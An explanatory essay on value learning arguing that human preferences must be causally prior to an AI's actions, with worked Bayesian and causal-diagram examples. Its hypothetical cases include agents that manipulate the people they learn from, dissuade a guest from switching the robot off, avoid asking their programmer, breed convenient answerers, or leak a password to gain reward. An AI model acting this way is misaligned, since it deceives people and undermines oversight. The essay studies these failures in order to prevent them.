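# Why value learning needs human preferences to be causally prior to the AI's actions

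## Value learners, Bayesian updating and causal graphs

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a system learns what people want instead of being given a finished goal. The system, called a value learner, starts out uncertain about people's preferences, learns about them from what people say and do, and acts on what it has learned. This approach assumes that, in the system's model of the world, people's preferences are causally prior to the system's actions, so that nothing it does can change them. If the assumption holds, people's words and choices are evidence about a fixed fact, and a system that weighs evidence correctly cannot expect to steer itself towards a more convenient conclusion. If the assumption fails, the easiest way for the system to get a high score may be to change what people want.

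### Why learn a reward function

A reward function, which much of the literature calls a utility function, is a rule that scores outcomes. An agent with a reward function picks the actions it predicts will lead to the highest score, so how well it serves people depends on whether the score tracks what they care about. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must therefore express happiness in computer code, which has no built-in term for it.

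Proxies for the real goal tend to fail when a system optimises them hard. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple system to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, then have a more intelligent system act to produce many of them. Soares argues that the best way to do this is to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. If the designers require the emotions to come from actual humans, the system might drug people, and if they forbid drugs, it might manipulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each patch rules out one such solution, and the system then searches for another. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares also gives a small real example from 2002, when Bird and Layzell used an algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks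 on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

As an alternative, Soares suggests that engineers might be able to train a system to recognise valuable outcomes from examples. They can already train one to recognise cats in videos this way, even though nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, reach the same idea from engineering practice. Designers start with a simple proxy, the agent finds an unintended behaviour that scores well, and the designers then complicate the proxy. If the agent instead learns the reward function from people while it works, they can correct the function as exploits appear.

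Learned rewards are now common practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a training method in which the optimisation relies entirely on a reward model that developers fit to human judgements. But a reward model that outputs a single score falls short of being a value learner, because the score does not represent uncertainty about which reward function is right.

### Dewey's value learner

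In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that represents this doubt explicitly. He objected to building very capable agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward signal, because the agent's goal is then the signal and not what humans value. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, illustrates the contrast with an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, whereas a value learner would treat it as evidence about something hidden. Tricking the owner into saying it more often would only make it worse evidence.

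In place of one utility function, Dewey's agent has a pool of possible ones, together with a probability for each that depends on the history, meaning the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. At each step it chooses its action by a weighted sum. With *h* for a complete history, from the first step to the last, the rule is:

chosen action = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | past, a) · Σᵤ U(h) · P(U | h)

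The formula is easiest to read from the right. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given that the complete history is h. U(h) is the score that U assigns to that history. Multiplying the two and summing over every U in the pool (Σᵤ) gives the average score of h, weighted by the probability of each U. P(h | past, a) is the probability of h, given everything that has happened so far and the action a that the agent is considering. It covers both the world's responses and the agent's own later choices. Weighting the average score of each possible complete history by this probability and summing (Σₕ) gives the expected score of a, and argmaxₐ selects the action with the highest expected score.

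The designer now has to supply P(U | h) rather than choose U, or, as Dewey puts it, tell the agent what counts as evidence about the unknown utility function.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes's rule is the standard way to turn evidence into probabilities. Suppose a kitchen robot does not know whether its user wants tea or coffee. The preference variable θ represents which drink the user wants. Before any conversation, the robot assigns prior probabilities of 0.4 to tea and 0.6 to coffee. It then asks the user. In its model, a user who wants tea says "tea" with probability 0.9, and a user who wants coffee says "tea" with probability 0.2, perhaps out of politeness because the kettle is already on. These are likelihoods, the probabilities of an observation for each value of θ.

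Bayes's rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales:

P(θ | observation) = P(observation | θ) · P(θ) / P(observation)

Suppose the user says "tea". The product is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for tea and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for coffee. Their sum, 0.48, is the overall probability of hearing "tea". Dividing each product by 0.48 gives posterior probabilities of 0.75 for tea and 0.25 for coffee. If the user had said "coffee", the same calculation would have given coffee a probability of about 0.92. Armstrong and colleagues apply the same rule to whole environments. An environment gains probability to the degree that it would have made the observed history likely.

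Likelihoods depend on the agent's action as well as on θ. If the robot asks "Coffee, as usual?", nine in ten people who want coffee might say "coffee", but so might half of those who want tea, to be agreeable. A robot that accounts for this assigns coffee a probability of only 0.73 after hearing that answer, because a leading question produces weaker evidence.

The same numbers show how Dewey's formula gives an agent a reason to learn. Suppose the right drink scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking the neutral question subtracts 0.05 for the delay. Without asking, the robot would serve coffee, with an expected score of 0.6. If it asks and then follows its posterior, its expected score is 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.92, or about 0.84, which falls to 0.79 after the deduction for delay. The robot therefore asks, even though nobody programmed it to seek information for its own sake.

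This works only because the formula scores each history with the probabilities that the agent will hold at the end of it. If it used the robot's present probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, asking would score about 0.45, which is worse than serving coffee straight away. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, warns that this mistake is easy to make without noticing. The resulting agent judges its future choices by its current values, so it tends to avoid finding out that those values are wrong.

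### Causal graphs

Bayes's rule updates beliefs on evidence without representing what causes what. Rain and a wet pavement are each evidence of the other, but hosing down the pavement will not make it rain. An agent that acts therefore also needs to know the direction of causation, which causal graphs record.

A causal graph consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows, which run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) take this definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. In their four-node example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which influences whether the security company calls. A directed path, such as burglar → alarm → call, follows the arrows forwards. When a directed path leads from one variable to another, the first is upstream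 of the second, and the second is downstream of the first.

The graph gives only the structure. A full causal model adds, for every node, its probabilities given the nodes with arrows into it, and the probability of any complete state of affairs is then the product of these pieces:

P(burglar, earthquake, alarm, call) = P(burglar) · P(earthquake) · P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) · P(call | alarm)

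Leaving an arrow out of the graph is as much a claim as drawing one. Here, the missing arrows mean that burglars do not cause earthquakes and that a burglar affects the phone only through the alarm.

Suppose a burglar comes on 1% of nights, and the alarm rings on 90% of those nights and on 2% of the others. Someone who hears the alarm should raise the probability of a burglar from 1% to about 31%, but someone who sets it off with the test button should leave the probability at 1%. Pearl writes the second case as do(alarm = on). In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an intervention on a variable as replacing whatever normally determines it with a fixed value. The arrows into the alarm then stop mattering, so its ringing is no longer evidence of a burglar. The arrow out of it works as before, so the company may well call. Intervening on a variable therefore changes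 only what lies downstream of it, while observing it can change what one should believe about variables both upstream and downstream.

Counterfactual questions differ from questions about interventions. *Causal Inference*, a 2025 review of the field's main frameworks, describes a person who could win $10,000 by predicting a coin flip, but guesses heads and loses. Intervening to change the guess from heads to tails would not affect the chance of winning. But because the coin landed tails, this person would have won by guessing tails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, causal models can be used to answer both kinds of question.

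### Causal influence diagrams

To reason about an agent's motives, we must mark which nodes in a causal graph it controls and which it is trying to maximise. A causal influence diagram does this with three types of node. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its utility or reward, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence. Dotted arrows into a square, called information links, show what the agent knows when it makes that decision. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can depend only on this information.

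In a diagram of the kitchen robot, one square represents how the robot phrases the question, and a second, later square represents the drink it serves. The user's answer is a circle, with solid arrows into it from the question and from θ, the user's preference. A dotted arrow runs from the answer to the serving decision. The reward is a diamond, with arrows into it from the drink and from θ. No dotted arrow leaves θ, because the robot cannot observe the preference directly.

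An instrumental goal is an event the agent has reason to bring about because it leads to more reward. The agent must be able to cause that event, and the event must raise the reward. This gives the directed-path rule: an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence X only if X lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to its reward. *Agent Incentives* proves this for diagrams with a single decision. If no directed path runs from the decision to X, the decision cannot change X, and if none runs from X to the reward, changing X does not change the reward, so in either case the agent gains nothing by trying to influence X.

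The paper gives the example of an algorithm that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The clicks depend on the user's opinions both before and after seeing the posts. Controlling either would help the algorithm, but it can influence only the later opinions, because no arrow runs from the posts to the original ones. The later opinions lie on a path from the algorithm's decision to its reward, so it may have reason to shift them. For instance, it might choose posts that stir strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

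In the robot's diagram no arrow enters θ, so the robot cannot have an instrumental goal to change what the user wants. It can have one to influence the user's answer, because a path leads from the question to the answer, then to the drink and the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* gives a second rule for when every path from a node to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions. In that case, the agent's only reason to influence the node is to make it more informative about something else. Since the answer affects the reward only through the robot's choice of drink, the robot has a reason to ask clearly but no reason to push for one answer over the other.

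Diagrams of this kind can rule out instrumental goals but cannot prove that they exist. As Everitt and colleagues point out, an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, and the actual probabilities may include no such dependence. An agent with no instrumental goal to influence a variable may still change it as a side effect of pursuing something else. The conclusions also depend on whether the arrows are drawn correctly. If the robot's question does change what the user wants, a diagram without that arrow may wrongly rule out an instrumental goal to influence those wants.

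### A belief or a rule?

In Dewey's formula, P(U | h) assigns a number to each pairing of a utility function with a history, but the formula doesn't specify a causal direction between them. Two quite different causal models can supply these numbers. In one, the user already wanted tea or coffee before answering, the answer is evidence of which, and P(U | h) is an ordinary posterior probability. In the other, the designer has stipulated that whichever drink the user names is the right one. The history then determines which utility function is correct, so there is nothing to discover until the user speaks.

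Armstrong and colleagues write ρ for a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions from histories, and η for a rule that assigns them from environments, where the agent has only beliefs about which environment it is in. The reward function is downstream of the agent's policy under ρ, because the policy helps to make the history, but not under η. ρ therefore places the choice of reward function on a path from the agent's decisions to its reward, so the directed-path rule no longer excludes a goal of influencing that choice.

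The P(U | h) in Dewey's formula could be a belief about a fact or a rule that makes one utility function correct. Dewey's talk of evidence suggests the first, but his formula works equally well with either, and commentators disagree over whether his learner would manipulate people. Appealing to the true nature of morality doesn't settle the question, because for Armstrong a moral fact is just a fact that the agent "has been programmed to consider relevant to its morality", so the programmer decides. One reader, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 21*, traced the disagreement to how the AI interprets its owner's word "friendly". The AI gains by forcing the owner to say it if it takes the word to be what makes an action good, but not if it takes the word to be a consequence of the action's being good.

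## The argument: a Bayesian cannot expect to move a fact it cannot cause

A patient who bribes a laboratory for a clean blood test learns nothing about their blood. The result is informative only because it depends on the blood, and the bribe breaks that dependence. If a value learner's P(U | h) is a belief about a fact, it likewise learns nothing about that fact by pushing people towards a convenient answer.

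### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. No action of the agent can change θ, the variable that fixes which reward function is right. In the causal graph, no directed path leads from an action to θ.
2. The agent has a prior for θ and a likelihood for every observation, given θ and its own action. It updates on what it observes by Bayes's rule.
3. The agent chooses its actions only on the basis of its history, so its choice of action carries no extra information about θ.
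4. The agent scores each possible history with the probabilities it would hold at the end of that history.

Two conclusions follow:

5. Whatever policy the agent adopts, its expected final probability for each value of θ equals its present probability. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
6. The agent cannot gain by slanting its evidence towards the reward function that is easiest to satisfy. (From 1 to 4.)

Premise 1 assumes that θ stands for an actual fact. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an early statement of the idea, requires the outcome of learning to depend only on some outside fact that the agent does not control. Its readers disagreed about whether human values provide such a fact. One thought that narrow preferences plausibly exist when the agent starts, but that preferences about the long-term future probably do not yet exist in enough detail to act on. Another replied that values are already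 implicit in the algorithm that a person's brain is running, which comes causally before anything the person does. The proofs below assume a fixed θ, so they cannot settle this dispute.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose the agent takes action a and will then see one of several possible observations, o. Before it looks, it can average the posterior probabilities it might end up with, weighting each by the chance of the observation that would produce it:

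Σₒ P(o | a) · P(θ | o, a)

= Σₒ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ | a)

= P(θ | a)

= P(θ)

The first line is the expected posterior. The second follows from Bayes's rule, because the posterior's denominator, P(o | a), cancels. The third follows because the agent must see something, so the likelihoods sum to 1 for any given θ and a. The last line uses premises 1 and 3. Since the action neither changes θ nor reveals anything about it, θ is exactly as probable given a as it was before.

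Only the last step depends on causation. The first three lines hold for any consistent set of probabilities, including those of an agent that can change θ. For such an agent, P(θ | a) would differ between actions, so it could choose among these distributions by choosing an action.

The result holds for the kitchen robot, whose prior for tea was 0.4. After the neutral question, it hears "tea" with probability 0.48 and raises its probability for tea to 0.75, or hears "coffee" with probability 0.52 and lowers it to about 0.08. The average is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4. After "Coffee, as usual?", it hears "coffee" with probability 0.74 and moves to 0.27, or hears "tea" with probability 0.26 and moves to 0.77. The average is 0.2 + 0.2, again 0.4. The leading question makes the answer "coffee" more common and weakens it as evidence by exactly the amount that keeps the average at 0.4.

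Eliezer Yudkowsky named this law in an essay called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He illustrates it with the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of the condemned. Accusers took a woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, since they believed witches put on a bold front. Probability theory rules this out, because if fear makes guilt more likely, calm must make it less likely. Yudkowsky concludes that no plan can be expected to raise one's confidence in a "fixed proposition", and premise 1 is the requirement that the proposition be fixed.

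Armstrong carries the law over to values. He writes C(u) for the fact that u is the correct utility function and requires, for every u and every action a, that

E( P(C(u) | a) ) = P(C(u))

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. In his setup, the designer has to impose it, because the agent may use any rule to get from histories to utility functions, but an agent that satisfies premises 1 to 3 meets it automatically. The agent can still learn a lot under this condition. A single answer may move the probability of a utility function from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, as long as the agent considers the two outcomes equally likely beforehand.

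Armstrong also notes the similarity to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, according to which an agent that knows its future probabilities should adopt them now. Suppose a robot is certain that a leading question will produce the answer "A". Hearing that answer should not change its mind, because if the answer were going to convince it, it should be convinced already.

### From one question to a whole policy

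An agent that works among people asks many questions and chooses each one based on earlier answers. Armstrong and colleagues prove the result for this general case. In their framework, an environment, written e here, gives the probability of each observation given any history and next action. The agent starts with a prior P(e) over environments. P(R | e) is the probability that the rule η assigns to reward function R in environment e. θ corresponds to whatever feature of the environment determines which reward function is right.

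They call a learning process ρ *uninfluenceable*, relative to the agent's prior, if there is some η such that, for every reward function R and every complete history h,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σₑ P(R | e) · P(e | h)

On the right-hand side, the history appears only in P(e | h), the ordinary Bayesian posterior for the environment. The agent uses the history to infer which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines the rest.

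Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Suppose the child knows that the parents agree, and thinks it equally likely that both would say "banker" or that both would say "doctor". The learning process is then uninfluenceable, because asking either parent only reveals which of these is true. If the child instead knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. A process that the agent can steer in this way is riggable.

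The proof needs one fact about histories. For a policy π, the probability of a history in environment e splits into two factors:

P(h | π, e) = π(h) · P(h | e)

Here π(h) is the product of the probabilities with which the policy chooses the actions in h, and P(h | e) is the product of the probabilities with which the environment returns the observations in h. The policy responds only to the history, so π(h) is the same number in every environment. Averaging over environments therefore gives P(h | π) = π(h) · P(h). The expected final probability of a reward function R is then:

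Σₕ P(h | π) · P(R | h, ρ)

= Σₕ P(h | π) · Σₑ P(R | e) · P(e | h)

= Σₑ P(R | e) · Σₕ π(h) · P(h) · [ P(h | e) · P(e) / P(h) ]

= Σₑ P(R | e) · P(e) · Σₕ π(h) · P(h | e)

= Σₑ P(R | e) · P(e)

The second line substitutes the definition of an uninfluenceable process. The third swaps the order of the sums, splits P(h | π) into its two factors and writes out P(e | h) by Bayes's rule. P(h) then cancels, which gives the fourth line. The last sum in that line adds up the probabilities of all complete histories under policy π in environment e, so it equals 1. The final line does not contain π, so the expected probability of each reward function is the same under every policy.

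The proof also works from any later point if we replace P(e) with the agent's probability for e given the history so far. The agent's probabilities therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* calls a learning process "unbiased" if the expected probability of each reward function does not depend on the policy.

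Conclusion 6 needs a little more, because it concerns the agent's score as well as its beliefs. Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy as the expected reward from whichever reward function the agent ends up with. The same cancellation turns that definition into the second line here:

value of π = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σᵣ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

= Σₑ P(e) · Σₕ P(h | π, e) · Σᵣ P(R | e) · R(h)

The second line measures how well the policy would do in each environment, judged by the reward functions that are right in that environment, and weights the result by P(e). The policy affects how well the agent does in each environment but not the weights. An agent with this objective is maximising a reward function that it does not know and cannot choose. It cannot raise its score by believing it is in an easier world, because its performance in the harder one still counts at its full weight.

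### Why honest information never lowers expected value

A learner that satisfies the premises has no reason to slant its evidence, and a theorem from decision theory shows that it has no reason to avoid evidence either, as a student might by putting off showing anyone an essay they suspect is bad. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with showing that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates on propositions learned for certain. Graves extends the result to people who update on uncertain information, which would cover a robot that only partly hears a reply.

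Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain Good's proof with an analogy. A government wants to maximise the nation's total income and can choose from several tax regimes. It could apply the single best regime everywhere, or give each state the regime that works best there. The tailored scheme does at least as well as the uniform one in every state, so it does at least as well in total.

For a value learner, the possible answers play the part of the states. Suppose θ is either A or B, and the agent must choose a dish d. Each answer o contributes the following amount to the expected score of serving d:

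S(d, o) = P(A, o) · U(d, A) + P(B, o) · U(d, B)

An agent that ignores the answer picks one dish for all cases and gets the largest available value of Σₒ S(d, o). An agent that uses the answer picks the best dish for each answer o, so its total is the sum of the largest S(d, o) for each o. This total cannot be smaller, because in each case the agent could have picked the first agent's dish. It is larger whenever, for some answer, another dish is strictly better than that one.

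This compares using the answer with asking and ignoring it. To compare asking with not asking, the joint probabilities P(A, o) must add up, over all answers o, to the original P(A), which is conservation of expected evidence again. If the question itself changed what people want, an agent that asked and ignored the answer would face different odds from one that never asked.

Good's theorem also requires the question to be free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that making the observation must not affect anything that the success of the available acts depends on. Changing θ is only one way to break this condition. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography but could first read a plot summary that reveals the villain. The summary is accurate and free to read, but it spoils the book. A robot that asks people what they would like for a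 surprise party has the same problem, because the question ruins the surprise even though it doesn't change their preferences.

Ahmed and Salow raise a subtler difficulty, about agents that cannot tell exactly what they have observed. Suppose an unmarked dial points in one of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction down to three neighbouring numbers, but the person looking cannot tell which three. If the dial points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so "even" gets a probability of two thirds, though 53 is odd. If the dial points at an even number, "odd" gets two thirds instead. If a bet on either costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, someone who does not look will decline both bets, but someone who looks will always buy the losing one, and could have foreseen this.

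In a variant of the case, the person gets slightly longer to look when the number is odd but cannot notice the extra time. The glance raises the probability of "odd" to 1 if the number is odd and to about 0.67 if it is even. The expected posterior is about 0.83, against a prior of 0.5, so conservation of expected evidence fails even though nobody can move the dial. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that it is controversial whether evidence works like this. Armstrong and colleagues avoid the issue by giving the agent an exact record of its own actions and observations. A robot with noisy microphones still satisfies that assumption if it treats the recorded sound as its observation and has a likelihood for that sound.

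### Two learners and two questions

A small example shows how an agent's incentives depend on whether P(U | h) is a belief about a fact or a rule that defines one. A robot can serve its guest dish A or dish B, and the guest wants one of them, each with probability 0.5. Serving A to someone who wants A is worth 10, serving B to someone who wants B is worth 6, and a mismatch is worth 0. Before serving, the robot can ask one of two questions. The neutral question gets a true answer 90% of the time, whatever the guest wants. The leading question always gets the answer "A".

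The first robot treats the answer as evidence about a preference the guest already has. If it doesn't ask, it should serve A, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 3 for B.

After the neutral question, it hears "A" half the time. The guest then wants A with probability 0.9, so serving A is worth 9. The other half the time it hears "B". The guest then wants B with probability 0.9, so serving B is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The neutral question is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 7.2.

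If the robot asks the leading question, it is certain to hear "A". Both kinds of guest would give that answer, so the probabilities stay at 0.5 and serving A is worth 5. The leading question is therefore worth no more than asking nothing, and the robot asks the neutral one.

Now take a robot for which the guest's answer defines the preference. If the guest says "A", then A is the right dish, and likewise for B. After the neutral question, the robot expects each answer with probability 0.5 and serves the dish the guest names, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. After the leading question, it serves A, which is now right by definition, and scores 10, so it chooses to ask the leading question.

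| Question | Expected by the robot that treats the answer as evidence | Expected by the robot for which the answer defines the preference | Average worth to the guest, if the preference already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.2 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Leading | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The last column is the same for both robots because they serve the same dishes after the same answers. Switching to the leading question raises the second robot's own score from 8 to 10 but lowers the guest's average outcome from 7.2 to 5. The first robot's expectations match the guest's outcomes in both rows.

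The difference between the two incentives also grows gradually with pressure. Suppose guests who want A always say so, while guests who want B give in and say "A" with probability q, where q measures how hard the robot pushes. The first robot's expected score is 8 − 3q and the second's is 8 + 2q. The scores are equal when q = 0. Any pressure lowers the first robot's expected score and raises the second's, so the second has an incentive to manipulate guests even when it can't fully control their answers.

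The first robot would score higher in a world where everyone wanted A, because satisfying that preference is worth 10 and satisfying the other is worth only 6. It still asks the neutral question because neither question can make people more likely to want A.

### Where θ stands in the graph

In the example, two features of the causal model changed together: whether the guest's answer was an effect of θ, and whether the robot's actions could alter θ. These can vary separately, which gives four cases.

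| | θ is not downstream of the agent's actions | θ is downstream of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| **θ is upstream of observations** | Ordinary learning. Answers are evidence, and the agent gains from clear questions and cannot expect to steer its conclusions. | Answers are evidence about something the agent can change. It can learn what people want, and it can also gain by making them want something easier. |
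| **θ is not upstream of observations** | The agent cannot steer θ and usually has nothing to learn from. It acts on its prior. | The agent's actions help to settle θ, for instance by producing the answer that defines it. The agent gains by producing a convenient answer. |

The argument covers the top left cell, where the first robot belongs. The second robot belongs in the bottom right.

In the top right cell, Bayes's rule still works. After acting, the robot can learn accurately from the guest's answers what the guest now wants. The first proof fails at its last line because P(θ | a) no longer equals P(θ). In the dinner example, a perfectly truthful answer would be worth 8, the most any question can achieve if the guest's preference doesn't change. An action that made every guest want A would be worth 10. Accurate beliefs therefore do not protect people from an agent that can really change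 what they want.

In the bottom left cell, the robot serves A for an expected score of 5 and has no reason to ask anything. But a robot can sometimes learn about θ without being able to steer it, even when θ does not cause the observation. The two may share a cause, as when a guest's upbringing shapes both their tastes and their accent. Or the observation may itself define θ but be something the robot cannot change, like an order the guest wrote down before anyone switched the robot on. So the missing path from actions to θ protects people from manipulation, while the arrow from θ to observations gives the agent something to learn from.

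*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) started a long exchange about whether actual proposals for value learning prevent the agent from influencing the preferences it learns. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. One critic could find only two ways to build a manipulative Bayesian learner. The designer could directly specify how the agent should react to people's words, without modelling what causes them to speak, or could specify a model in which the agent's actions affect people's preferences. The critic saw no reason to do either. Armstrong answered that preventing the agent from influencing preferences is not easy and that most proposals fail to do it.

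The critic also considered a model that is in the right cell but has the wrong numbers. Suppose the first robot wrongly believes that the leading question gets true answers 90% of the time, like the neutral one. It then values both questions at 7.2 and has no reason to prefer the leading one. If the robot happens to ask the leading question, it will hear "A", raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 and serve A, so the guest gets 5 on average. Anyone who knows how guests respond could have predicted this shift, but the robot could not, because conservation of expected evidence applies only to expectations computed from the agent's own model. The error harms the guest as much as deliberate manipulation would, but it gives the robot no motive to seek out the leading question. How far a bad likelihood can lead an agent astray depends on how designers write the model.

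### Pressure and persuasion that the argument allows

The argument removes one motive for influencing people but leaves others, including one that comes from learning itself. Suppose the robot has a third option, an interrogation that gets a true answer 99% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.99 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 6 = 7.92, which is 0.72 more than for the polite question. The robot will interrogate its guests unless the reward functions it considers possible subtract more than 0.72 for the guests' discomfort. The premises do not guarantee such a penalty, because they ensure that the agent values accurate answers but do not restrict how it gets them.

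Armstrong lists ways an advanced agent could manipulate the answers it receives. It could choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired or especially alert, phrase its questions ambiguously, or bribe and threaten them. Several of these would be pointless for an agent in the top left cell. Paying someone to say "A", or taking over the channel and typing "A" in, makes the answer uninformative. But paying someone to be truthful, threatening to punish lies, or reading a guest's diary can make the answer more informative. The agent has a reason to do any of these if it expects the gain in accuracy to outweigh the drawbacks included in its reward functions.

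An agent may also influence people for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. Suppose one guest in five leaves before the food arrives, regardless of what they wanted, and the robot then scores 0. Its expected score after the neutral question falls from 7.2 to 5.76, so persuading every guest to stay would raise it by 1.44. A directed path runs from the robot's words through the guest's presence to the reward, without passing through θ. The robot has the same kind of reason to dissuade a guest from switching it off.

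The robot may even have a reason to change people's tastes. If θ records what the guest wanted on arrival, making the guest like A more doesn't change which dish is right. But if guests who like A are less likely to walk out, the robot gains by making them like it.

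## What happens when the agent can steer what it learns

If an agent's actions can change which reward function counts as right, learning may conflict with getting a high score. The agent may avoid a question because it can guess the answer, or go to some trouble to hear an answer it already expects.

### Cake or Death

Armstrong illustrates both problems with an agent that does not know whether it should bake people cakes or kill them, a choice he borrows from an Eddie Izzard sketch. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that scores 1 for every cake and one that scores 1 for every death. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer which is right, and it will treat the answer as final.

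In the naive version of the problem, the agent judges its future acts by its present values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 by those values. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5. The two answers are equally likely, so asking has an expected value of 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, because the agent will then cause three deaths for certain, so it doesn't ask.

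Premise 4 rules out this mistake. *Cake, or death!*, an earlier forum post on the problem, gives the corrected calculation. The cake is worth 1 and the three deaths are worth 3, so asking is worth 2 and the agent asks.

In the sophisticated version, the corrected agent has also worked out that the programmer will say "cake" if asked. If it asks, it will become certain that cake is right, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 each, and killing three people has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So the agent again prefers not to ask, and it kills three people even though it can predict the programmer's answer.

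| Agent | Asking is worth | Not asking is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Judges future acts by present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Judges them by future values, cannot predict the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| Judges them by future values, expects "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

The numbers in the top and bottom rows match only by coincidence. The naive agent avoids the question because it might come to hold values it doesn't hold now. The sophisticated agent avoids it because the values it would acquire are harder to satisfy, not because it is attached to its present ones. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would sacrifice anything worth less than 1.5 to hear the word "cake". Armstrong warns that such sacrifices could involve painful effects on people.

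The sophisticated agent violates conservation of expected ethics. It now assigns cake a probability of 0.5, but it expects to assign 1 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't. *Cake, or death!* attributes this to a badly designed P(C(u) | w), the probability that utility function u is correct in world w. That probability changes when the agent hears an answer but not when it works out what the answer would be.

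Whether this problem arises depends on how the designer defines a "world". In the post, a world contains only what actually happens, so a world in which the agent never asks contains no answer. One reader objected that a possible world should specify what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies. That seems to remove the problem, because an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" is already in a world where cake is right, whether or not it asks. In that world three deaths are worth 0 and a cake is worth 1, so the agent gains nothing by not asking. This change amounts to replacing a rule about histories with a rule about environments, which is how Armstrong and colleagues define an uninfluenceable process.

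An agent may also be able to choose who answers. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes a world with 100 people called Happy Harry, who all say "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who says "death". The agent can ask either kind of person. It also incubates the next generation of 1,000 people and decides how many will be Harrys and how many Gertrudes. Making the agent poll everyone would not solve the problem, because it could first create 1,000 more Gertrudes.

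### The definition of a riggable process

The child who asks a parent about a career faces a milder form of the same choice. Armstrong and colleagues use this example to define rigging. Their definition relies on the fact that reward functions can be averaged. The average of two functions gives each outcome the average of their two scores, so it is itself a reward function. For a complete history h, the learning process ρ therefore has an expected reward function:

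e(h) = Σᵣ P(R | h, ρ) · R

Before the agent acts, it doesn't know which complete history will occur. Averaging e(h) over the histories that policy π might produce gives the reward function that the agent expects to end with:

Σₕ P(h | past, π) · e(h)

The process is unriggable if, at every point in every history, this sum is the same for all policies. Otherwise it is riggable. The definition uses the average reward function rather than the separate probabilities because a policy's value depends only on the average. For example, a process that always returns an equal mixture of two reward functions gives an agent the same incentives as one that always assigns each function a probability of 0.5.

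In the career example, the banker reward function R_B scores 10 and the doctor function R_D scores 1, whichever parent the child asks. Let m be the child's probability that the mother would say "banker" and f the probability that the father would. Asking the mother gives an expected reward function of m · R_B + (1 − m) · R_D, and asking the father gives the same expression with f in place of m. The process is therefore riggable whenever m and f differ. The expected score is 1 + 9m for asking the mother and 1 + 9f for asking the father, so even a small difference matters. If m is 0.6 and f is 0.5, the child expects 6.4 from asking the mother and 5.5 from asking the father.

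When the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", m = 1 and f = 0, so the child asks the mother and scores 10 instead of 1.

### Rules that look like learning

Whether a process is riggable depends on what the agent knows and can do, as well as on the rule for updating. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that guards the private part of a forum. The bot is rewarded for admitting users who have a right to enter, and it takes knowledge of a password as proof of that right. If the bot can only send a fixed message asking for the password, the process is unriggable. If it can send any message, it can tell every user the password and then admit them all. The rule for checking users is the same in both cases, but the wider choice of messages lets the bot's action affect the fact it was supposed to check. The post classes this as wireheading, in which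 an agent gets reward by interfering with whatever determines the reward.

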